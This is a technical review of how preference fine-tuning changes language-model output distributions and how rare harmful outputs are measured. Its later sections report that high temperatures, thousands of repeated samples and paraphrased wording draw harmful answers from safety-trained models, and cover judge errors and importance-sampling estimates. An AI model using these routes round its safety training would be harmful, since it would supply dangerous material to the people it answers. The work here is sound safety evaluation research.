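The new target distribution is the standard one raised to the power β/α and rescaled. Slocum and colleagues call α/β a global temperature because it acts on the probabilities of whole responses. It never changes the order of responses from most to least likely. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time and can change which response is most likely, as greedy decoding did in the dog's-name example.

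When labellers split 80/20 and β = 0.1, standard DPO's target makes the majority answer about a million times as likely as the minority one. A global temperature of 2 reduces this ratio to 1,024 to one, and recovering the original four to one requires a temperature of 10. In theory, then, a moderate temperature still leaves minority opinions very rare, though it may restore variety among responses that people like almost equally.

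Slocum and colleagues found that a middle setting worked best. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic-HH, sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, and paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. In all nine pairings, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than sampling from a DPO model at higher ordinary temperatures. It beat DPO combined with methods that discard unlikely tokens in only six of the nine.

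Variety helped only on hard mathematics problems, while standard DPO did best on easy and medium ones. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest school problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than standard DPO and 4% more than DPO at a raised temperature. It needed 84 attempts to match standard DPO's result with 128.

Soft Preference Learning also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the probability a model gave an answer was closer to the answer's chance of being right. DPO made calibration worse than in the supervised model it started from, while Soft Preference Learning at higher global temperatures improved on that model's calibration, with similar accuracy.

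The data and algorithm were otherwise the same, so these experiments are good evidence that the weights in the preference objective affect variety among likely outputs, but they don't show that the trained models reached their targets. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, a text that is 10^10 times rarer than another under the reference model becomes only ten times rarer if their rewards are equal. There are about 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so this much flattening would make the exact target almost entirely gibberish unless the reward gaps were enormous. But Slocum and colleagues report that even at very high global temperatures, their models' responses never became mostly nonsensical.

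## Whether raising the temperature brings the pretrained model back

If preference fine-tuning only made likely responses likelier and unlikely ones rarer, a user could undo it by raising the temperature. The sharpening account holds that it does roughly this. In its exact form, the aligned distribution is the reference distribution raised to a power α greater than 1 and rescaled:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')^{\alpha}}$$

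Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Raising these to the power α = 3 gives 0.343 and 0.027, which rescale to about 0.93 and 0.07. Sampling at a temperature of 3 raises the new probabilities to the power 1/3 and, after rescaling, returns 0.7 and 0.3. If the account were exactly right, changing the temperature alone would recover the whole original distribution, including its tail.

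RLHF can produce this result, but only with an unusual reward. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show that the KL-penalised optimum is a power of the reference model when the reward is

$$r(y) = \beta(\alpha - 1)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

For a higher temperature to bring the pretrained model back, the reward model would have to score responses according to their probability under the reference model. With two possible answers and β = 0.1, the answer with probability 0.7 would need to score 0.17 points more than the other.

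Other rewards can change how the responses rank by probability, and adjusting the temperature can't restore the original ranking. In the earlier three-response example, the reference probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, and the target at β = 0.5 was 21.2%, 78.3% and 0.5%. Sampling from that target at a temperature of 3 gives 35%, 55% and 10%. The third response is back at its reference probability, but the second is still more likely than the first. Higher temperatures only push all three towards a third each.

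Raising every response's probability to the same positive power and rescaling keeps individual responses in the same order of likelihood, but it can change which kind of response is most common. Suppose the reference model refuses a request 30% of the time, using ten equally likely wordings, and complies 70% of the time, in 10,000 equally likely ways. Each refusal then has a probability of 3%, and each compliant answer 0.007%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them raises the share of refusals to 99.5%. Pure sharpening can therefore turn a model that usually complies into one that almost always refuses, so a proper test of the sharpening account requires the probabilities of individual outputs.

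Even a perfect reversal would recover only the reference model, which supervised fine-tuning has usually moved away from the pretrained one.

### One token at a time

The power in the sharpening account applies to whole responses, like Slocum and colleagues' global temperature. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that applying it to each next token, as ordinary temperature does, produces a different distribution. A whole-response power raises each completion's probability to the power α and then adds up the completions that share a next token, whereas temperature adds them up first. Compared with a low temperature, a whole-response power therefore favours tokens that lead to a few likely completions over tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

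In the dog's-name example, "Maybe" opened 60% of responses and led to three names, while "Rex" opened 40% and nearly always ended the response. Suppose training squares the probabilities of whole responses, and count the occasional text after "Rex" as one longer name. "Rex" then opens 52% of responses. Setting the temperature to 2 restores the original proportions among Luna, Milo and Bella, but "Rex" still opens 51% of responses rather than the original 40%. Temperature doesn't undo the change at the first token because training changed that token's probabilities according to what could follow it, and nothing follows the last token.

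So even if preference training had sharpened whole responses exactly, the ordinary temperature setting would only approximately reverse it.

### Calibration after preference training

The early evidence that raising the temperature helps came from tests of calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested an RLHF policy as a side experiment. The policy looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5, the same for every task, largely fixed this. At that temperature, a confidence of 95% in one of two answers becomes 76%. The paper also cites a similar earlier result for gender bias, where RLHF policies scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. It includes a caution that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't repair.

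One temperature setting worked across several tasks, which supports the idea that fine-tuning raises the pretrained model's probabilities to a roughly uniform power. But calibration is a lenient test. It requires a model to be right on about 80% of the questions where it is 80% confident, and two models can both meet that requirement while preferring different answers to the same questions. Changing the temperature never changes which answer is most likely, so it can correct the model's confidence without reversing any of the changes fine-tuning made to its preferred answers.

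Later work has moved away from a single temperature. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, found that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts, so they trained a small addition to the model that predicts a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% or more over earlier methods on three benchmarks. If RLHF had raised the probabilities of all answers to the same power, there would have been much less room for improvement. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) replaces the fixed correction with training on two linked objectives, one to reduce overconfidence and one to preserve the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong.

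*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes language models as fairly well calibrated after pretraining, with both reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning putting that calibration at risk. Adjusting the temperature remains a common repair, but researchers fit it to labelled data. A good fit shows that the model was overconfident, which isn't enough to show that its old distribution has returned.

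Models also express confidence through their wording. In an experiment described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models still preferred confident expressions to hedged ones at the maximum temperature setting. The reward used in training is a likely source of this preference. An open reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain answers, 0.82 to answers with a confident expression, and −1.86 to answers with a hedge. If the reference model preferred hedged wording and training on such scores reversed that preference, raising the temperature would narrow the new gap but not restore the original order. The experiment can't show that this happened, because a preference for confident wording that was already in the reference model would also persist at a higher temperature.

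### Temperature and story variety

Preference-tuned models tend to write similar stories, and raising the temperature is the obvious way to try to make them more varied. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) used prompts from a Reddit writing forum to compare checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. A judge read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. Self-similarity is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge chose a second story by the same model over a story from a different source. In the temperature experiment, the judge was a small trained model that agreed with human annotators 77% of the time.

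As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1, the supervised model's self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9%, while that of the two later checkpoints hardly changed. Varying top-p between 0.85 and 1 had no consistent effect on any of the three models.

This is a clear negative result for a user who hopes to get varied stories from ordinary settings. It is less informative as a test of the sharpening account, because D K and Hatzel never raised the temperature above 1. A distribution that is already very sharp responds little to further sharpening. In the two-answer example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the reference model's leading answer from 70% to 84%, but the sharpened model's only from 93% to 99%. Both accounts therefore predict that the DPO checkpoint would be insensitive to temperature in this range. Temperatures of 2 or 3 would distinguish the accounts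 better, provided the text stayed coherent. Self-similarity is also relative to the other stories in the comparison, so it can miss a change that affects several checkpoints at once.

Hamilton and Mimno found stock story words that are rarer in OLMo's pretraining data than in its preference data, which hints that preference training changed the ranking of outputs by likelihood. If lighthouse stories were individually less likely than other stories before preference training and more likely afterwards, no temperature would restore the old ranking. Word counts can't confirm that the ranking changed, because a rare kind of story can still include individually likely texts.

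### The probability–quality trade-off

A more direct objection to pure sharpening concerns what the rewards favour. Taking logarithms of the target distribution gives

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

Over a large set of samples from π*, the left-hand side averages close to a constant, the negative entropy of π*. The average log-probability under the reference model plus the average reward divided by β must then be nearly constant too. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) derive this result in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* and conclude that the two averages trade off linearly. At β = 0.1, a set of samples whose average reward is 0.1 points higher has an average log-probability about 1 lower under the reference model, which makes a typical response about 2.7 times less likely under that model.

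The result concerns averages over many responses. The trend among single responses can differ, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Tan and colleagues observed both the trade-off and the paradox in experiments with toy models and with open RLHF-tuned models. They also found that sampling methods such as top-p can be used to select a point along the trade-off, giving up some reward for text that is more likely under the original model, or the reverse.

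Under exact sharpening, this trade-off could not occur. The reward would be the reference model's log-probability on a different scale, so average reward and average log-probability would rise and fall together. When sets of samples gain reward by becoming less likely under the reference model, the reward must contain something else. However, for any aligned model, one can construct an implied reward that satisfies the equation automatically, as DPO does. The trade-off is therefore evidence against sharpening only when the reward comes from an independent source, such as a separately trained reward model.

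### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Researchers have tested the sharpening account most thoroughly for RLVR. The comparison with preference training is indirect, but the account is likely to hold for correct answers, because a competent base model often assigns them high probability already.

Karan and Du asked whether sampling from a sharpened base model could replace the training. The rescaling sum is too large to compute, so they approximated the power distribution by writing a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, the procedure repeatedly picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the base model's probabilities raised to the fourth power. This takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt on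 competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After GRPO on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Sampling the base model at a low temperature recovered about two-thirds of GRPO's gain in mathematics, and power sampling recovered most of the rest. The GRPO model's responses were also concentrated among those to which the base model gave the highest probability. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) summarises a related interpretation that such methods add no information to a model and only make good solutions easier to sample.

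Talwar and colleagues dispute what these experiments measured. They found that power samplers do not reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation, and instead in effect search for likely text. One such sampler keeps many partial responses in parallel and periodically copies the most promising. When it started with 64 responses, the effective number fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the finished responses had only six distinct beginnings among them. Generating several low-temperature responses and keeping the one with the highest average token probability often did as well.

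Talwar and colleagues then trained models towards the power distribution, using the log-probability reward given above. With α = 4, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 78.4% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 75.4% at a low temperature and 73.1% with ordinary sampling. When they trained the base version of the same model, it collapsed into very short answers. Raising the probability of whole responses to a power favours short texts, because each extra token lowers a response's probability. Yoshida and colleagues similarly found that the most likely response to many prompts was empty. In Karan and Du's experiment, however, GRPO lengthened the average response from 600 to 671 tokens. Literal sharpening of whole responses should shorten them, so it describes that training poorly.

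Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two kinds of reward in the same training procedure. Rewarding Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for text to which the starting model gave high probability brought its MATH500 score to 63.5% at the best checkpoint, but the score collapsed to 19.6% by the end of the run. Rewarding correct answers gave a stable 66.9%. The collapse again involved short responses, and it largely disappeared when the likelihood calculation left out the end-of-response token. On harder competition problems with a stronger model, sharpening at sampling time did worse than ordinary sampling, while rewarding correct answers during training still helped.

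The difference between easy and hard problems follows from a simple formula. If P is the total probability of correct answers under the power distribution, then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta$$

where δ is the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones, with both averages taken under the current power distribution. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this gap to identify when sharpening helps. When the model finds its mistakes more likely than its correct answers, δ is negative and a larger exponent makes it wrong more often. A reward for correctness can still improve the model in that case, by changing the order.

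Chess allows a direct test, because a position has few enough legal moves to compare the whole distribution before and after training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games, then on worked puzzles, then with GRPO, which rewarded them for solving puzzles. For a 50-million-parameter model, they looked for the single exponent that best turned one stage's move probabilities into the next stage's. The last column gives the proportion of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two stages that this exponent removed.

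| Stages compared | Best exponent | Change explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained to supervised | 0.57 | −1% |
| Supervised to 100 steps of reinforcement learning | 1.15 | 9% |
| Supervised to 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 1.35 | 17% |

Reinforcement learning sharpened the model on average, but raising the supervised model's probabilities to a single power explained only a sixth of the change. Letting the exponent vary between positions explained a median of 49% of the change, with half of the exponents between 1.14 and 2.81. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the supervised model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move that the supervised model already favoured.

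The first row matters most for recovering the pretrained model. Supervised fine-tuning flattened the distribution, and no power of the pretrained probabilities came close to matching the result, so no temperature could reverse the change. These are tiny models in a narrow domain, trained on correctness rather than preferences. The same fit would be easy to run on a language model's checkpoints before and after DPO, using questions with a fixed list of short answers. It would test the sharpening account much better than calibration does.

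### Refusals at high temperature

If raising the temperature brought the pretrained model back, this would be most worrying for requests that the aligned model refuses. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models were supposed to refuse. They recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten responses to each prompt at higher temperatures. A panel of three judge models labelled the results.

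At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of sampled responses to those prompts were still coherent refusals, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across models and datasets. Most of the drop came at the higher temperatures. For Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, the share was 99.7% at a temperature of 1, 98.6% at 1.5 and 92.0% at 2. With ten samples per prompt, however, the models gave at least one coherent non-refusal to between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model.

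These non-refusals were concentrated on certain prompts. If every response had an independent 8.1% chance of failing to refuse, 57% of prompts would have produced at least one failure in ten samples. The observed figures are lower partly because some failures were incoherent text and partly because some prompts are much closer to the refusal boundary than others. A coherent non-refusal is not necessarily harmful, particularly since some of the refused prompts were harmless and only sounded dangerous.

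Refusals persist at higher temperatures partly because the model's internal state largely determines them before it writes anything. A simple classifier using the network's internal state at the last token of the prompt could predict almost perfectly whether the greedy response would be a refusal. Temperature changes only how the software draws tokens from the network's scores. In Qwen2.5-7B, 43% of samples at a temperature of 2 departed from the usual refusal opening within four tokens, but about half of these still refused in different words. Pretrained models are less disposed to refuse. Qi and colleagues' base models, given harmful instructions and no fixed opening, responded harmfully most of the time.

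All of these results depend on truncated sampling. Suppose a refusal's first token has a probability of 0.99, and a hundred other tokens have 0.0001 each. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and then rescales them to sum to 1. The square root raises each of the hundred from 0.0001 to 0.01, so after rescaling the refusal token falls to 0.50. If sampling is then limited to the 20 most likely tokens, the refusal token rises back to 0.84. Six of the seven models used a limit of this kind, at 20 or 64 tokens. The experiment therefore covers moderately unlikely tokens but not the deep tail.

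Weaker truncation did not recover the base model's behavior. With Llama's default top-p of 0.9 and no other limit, 70.5% of responses were degenerate at a temperature of 1.5 and 99.97% at 2, so Howard and colleagues switched that model to a stricter truncation method. A base model, by contrast, writes mostly coherent text at a temperature of 1. Temperatures this high make an aligned model more likely to produce nonsensical tokens that are normally very unlikely under both models, and a few of them are enough to make a response incoherent.

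Their remedy, refusal-gated decoding, turns off sampling when the model would normally refuse. The software generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of the model's known refusal openings. If they match, it continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and samples from the original prompt at the high temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. It also reduced the share of refused prompts that produced a coherent non-refusal at least once in ten samples, to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for prompts the model did not refuse, and at least 98.1% of those prompts still got an ordinary high-temperature sample. The method does not protect against harmful prompts that the model already answers under greedy decoding.

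## How often harmful outputs appear under repeated sampling

A model that refuses a request once may comply if someone keeps sending it, even at an ordinary temperature. To measure this, Angell and colleagues took 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, and sent them without any jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). They sampled 10,000 responses to each request from each of five safety-trained models at a temperature of 1. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

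| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, the number rose from one request to about 56. These percentages are not rates of harmful responses, because a request counts if even one of its 10,000 responses is harmful. A request with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful response each time has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 samples. The other requests may not be safe either, because after 10,000 harmless responses, the true probability of a harmful one could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

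The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, one model complies 1% of the time with each of 20 and almost never with the rest, while another complies 0.05% of the time with each of 80. After 100 samples per request, the first model will have responded harmfully to about 13 requests and the second to about 4. After 10,000 samples per request, the first will have responded harmfully to about 20 and the second to about 79, though the first still produces five times as many harmful responses overall.

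*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this spread by assuming that the probabilities for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests with at least one harmful response is then about

$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

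where a and b set the curve's shape and Γ is the gamma function. The more requests have probabilities close to zero, the smaller a is. With a = 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests that have produced nothing harmful. If every request had a probability of one in 10,000, that share would instead fall from 37% at 10,000 attempts to 0.005% at 100,000.

Most safety tests use far fewer samples. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three per prompt, and ten or more for deployment decisions. That is enough to find a model's usual response to a prompt, but ten samples will almost always miss a response with a probability of one in 10,000.

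### Errors by the judge

A judge that checks thousands of responses has many chances to flag a safe one by mistake. Even with a perfectly safe model, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would report at least one harmful response for 63% of requests, which is almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

The Olmo result makes false alarms a less likely explanation. If they were equally common on every request, a rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have led the judge to flag more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. At that rate, false alarms would account for at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. But the judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of refusal than on another's. Having people read a random sample of the flagged responses would show how many were really harmful.

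The measured rate of harmful outputs under repeated sampling can depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 100%. A model judge that also considered how specific and convincing the answers were gave 50%. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. With a single response per request, both methods gave 0%, so repeated sampling exposed unsafe behaviour under either definition.

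### Importance sampling

Ten thousand responses to each of 313 requests comes to more than three million responses per model. Importance sampling requires fewer responses. It samples from a different model, called the proposal, that produces harmful responses more often, and then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

Suppose the target model gives one particular harmful response with probability 0.0001. There is a 90% chance that it won't appear in 1,000 ordinary samples. If the proposal gives the same response with probability 0.2, it will appear about 200 times in 1,000 samples from the proposal. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 instead of 1, so the estimate is 200 × 0.0005/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability. The estimate is typically off by about 6%, and ordinary sampling would need 2.5 million responses to be as precise.

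In general, with k responses drawn from the proposal q, the estimate is

$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where p is the target model's probability and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the target can.

The estimate can still be wrong in almost every run. Suppose a second harmful response has a probability of 0.0003 under the target but only 0.0001 under the proposal, which brings the true total to 0.0004. About 90% of runs with 1,000 samples miss the second response and give an estimate of about 0.0001, a quarter of the true value. In most of the other runs it appears once, with a weight of 3, and the estimate jumps to about 0.0031, nearly eight times the true value. A typical estimate is therefore too low when the proposal gives too little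 probability to some kinds of harmful response.

Angell and colleagues made their proposal distributions by altering each target model's internal activations so that it refused less often. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer. But they could only check the method against 10,000 ordinary samples, and they left out requests for which those samples contained nothing harmful, so the comparison doesn't test the smallest estimates.

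In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and got less accurate results. The table shows the errors in the average of five runs, relative to 10,000 ordinary samples.

| Type of request | Probability from ordinary sampling | Error, Angell and colleagues' method | Error, weighted ensemble |
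|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

The weighted ensemble samples only from the target model. At intervals it copies unfinished responses that seem likely to become harmful and drops some of the others, keeping track of how much probability each one represents. This rerun is a weak test of importance sampling because harmful responses were about as rare under the proposal (2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of samples) as under the target model, so the proposal had little advantage. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would have had typical errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, which is better than the weighted ensemble on the first two types of request and about the same on the third.

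In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues estimated the probability that a small story-writing model would produce a toxic story, then reused the same samples with a broader definition of toxicity. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58% because the proposal concentrated on stories that met the original definition and missed others that met only the broader one. The method estimated the probability at 0.012%, when the true figure was about 0.029%.

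### How far to trust the smallest estimates

Some of Angell and colleagues' estimates are extremely small. They estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² that Phi-4 would respond harmfully when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. If the model were asked this a billion times a day, it would respond harmfully about once every six months.

If that figure is right, penalties on sampled responses can't have directly made the response this rare, since a training run would never sample it. Training could have made it less likely indirectly, by penalising similar responses or through supervised examples of refusals. The response may also have been very unlikely before safety training began. Angell and colleagues tested released models, so their results don't separate these causes or isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

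There are good reasons to doubt the figure. It rests on a few hundred samples from the proposal, whereas ruling out a higher probability by ordinary sampling would take about 600 billion harmless responses. In effect, the estimate adds up the probabilities of only the kinds of harmful response that the proposal found. If the proposal missed another kind with a probability of one in 100,000, the true total would be two million times the estimate.

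Small differences between the two models also compound, because the weight of a response is a product over all its tokens. If the proposal makes each of 200 tokens 10% more likely than the target does, the weight shrinks by a factor of about 190 million. Angell and colleagues also chose a single proposal for each model using a tenth of the requests, then applied it to all the requests, so it may suit some of them badly. For the same question, their estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero. A softmax model can't give a response a probability of zero, so this only means that the judge considered none of the samples harmful.

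Tests on events of known probability show how large the errors can be. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate proposal for each of more than 300 rare events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates were within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the true value on average. The method was still over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The events, such as whether a given token appeared, were easier to verify than harmfulness, so an estimate of 10⁻¹² for harmful responses could easily be off by a larger factor.

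In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) found that estimates were less reliable when a failure could take several forms. They studied versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to avoid certain failures, such as writing insecure code. Reweighting worked well on short expressions that could go wrong in only one way, but was sometimes far off on whole functions. Their alternative reverses the fine-tuning far enough to make failures common, then uses the token probabilities of the failures in a single batch to extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model. With both techniques available, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured failure rates, the lowest of which was about one in 100,000. Harmful answers in ordinary language can take many more forms than a faulty function, so their rates may be harder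 to estimate.

The evidence that harmful responses survive fine-tuning is stronger than the evidence that fine-tuning makes some of them extremely rare. Under ordinary sampling, three of the five models gave at least one harmful response to most requests, and the only uncertainty in this result comes from the judge's errors. The smallest estimates suggest that some harmful responses are far rarer than one in 10,000, but they don't establish how much rarer.

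### Rewording the request

The probability of a harmful response to one wording of a request is a poor guide to the probability for another wording, even when the first is low. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to get around safeguards. They then estimated the probability of a harmful response to each paraphrase. For two of the requests, the table compares the original wording with the paraphrase that had the highest estimate.

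| Request | Model | Original | Riskiest of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference, and the original figures may be too low. Angell and colleagues therefore drew 100 fresh, ordinary samples for each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the requests with the original wording and to 61% with the riskiest paraphrase. The figures rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models are therefore sensitive to wording, although the exact ratios are not reliable.

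Some paraphrases changed the request's meaning. One original asked which household cleaners the user could use to poison a neighbour's dog, while its paraphrase asked which ones might poison the dog. A worried neighbour could ask the second question, so some of the increase may come from requests that sound more innocent. However, the two gender questions put to Phi-4, which ask how to make someone feel inferior and how to belittle them, mean much the same.

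For a user who doesn't care about exact wording, the risk depends mostly on the riskiest paraphrases of a prompt. If one paraphrase in 25 has a 14% chance of a harmful response and the others have none, a randomly chosen paraphrase has a 0.56% chance. Changing the original prompt's probability from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹² would barely affect that average.

### From test requests to deployment

Since risk is concentrated in a few requests, a developer needs to know how bad the worst ones will be among millions that nobody has tested. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of a harmful response is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

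$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 99.9% of requests are below 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests exceeds 10%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their paraphrases and predicted the worst-case risk in the remaining 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides. The approach also can't predict a probability higher than any in the test set.

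Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, offers a way to extrapolate further. Jones and colleagues use it to forecast Q(n), the probability that only one request in n exceeds. They assume that for large n

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest requests in the test set. Suppose the value exceeded by one request in 100 is 10⁻⁸, and by one in 1,000 is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests that produced nothing harmful could therefore predict a serious failure in a deployment a hundred times larger.

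Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The requests sought information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test requests.

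To save computation, these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling. This understates the risk because a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per request and checked for a key term, and the forecasts were still accurate. Importance sampling could provide better probability estimates for the same formula. The forecasts would still assume that deployment requests resemble the test requests, which fails if attackers adapt. They were tested only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set.

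Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fix the decoding and vary the input instead. They estimate how often random text will make a particular token the model's top choice. They studied transformers with one, two and four layers and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured using over four billion inputs. Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that trigger the token. In their example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. They therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, which doesn't require finding inputs that trigger the token.

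Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while the earlier extrapolation method tends to overestimate. Their own method had less bias, but the extrapolation method scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. A developer might reasonably prefer overestimating the probability of a catastrophic failure to underestimating it.

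*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead explores possible responses with a Markov chain, a random walk that makes small changes to a text and favours versions closer to the rare event. Its experiments were about the readability of stories written by a small model. Yang and colleagues tried the method on events rarer than about one in 100,000 and found no examples, probably because small changes seldom turn an ordinary text into a very different kind of text.

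### Larger models and reasoning models

The five models that Angell and colleagues tested are small by current standards, with 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters. The smallest did worst, but size doesn't explain the whole ranking, because Olmo-3-7B did better than Phi-4, which is twice as large. Differences in training probably matter as much as size. Five models from four developers are too few to predict how a much larger model would behave.

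None of the five models writes out its reasoning before answering. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their estimator to models that do, but its weights would have to cover every token of the reasoning. If the proposal and target probabilities differed by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 5,000-token response would change by a factor of about 4 × 10²¹. The method also needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems.

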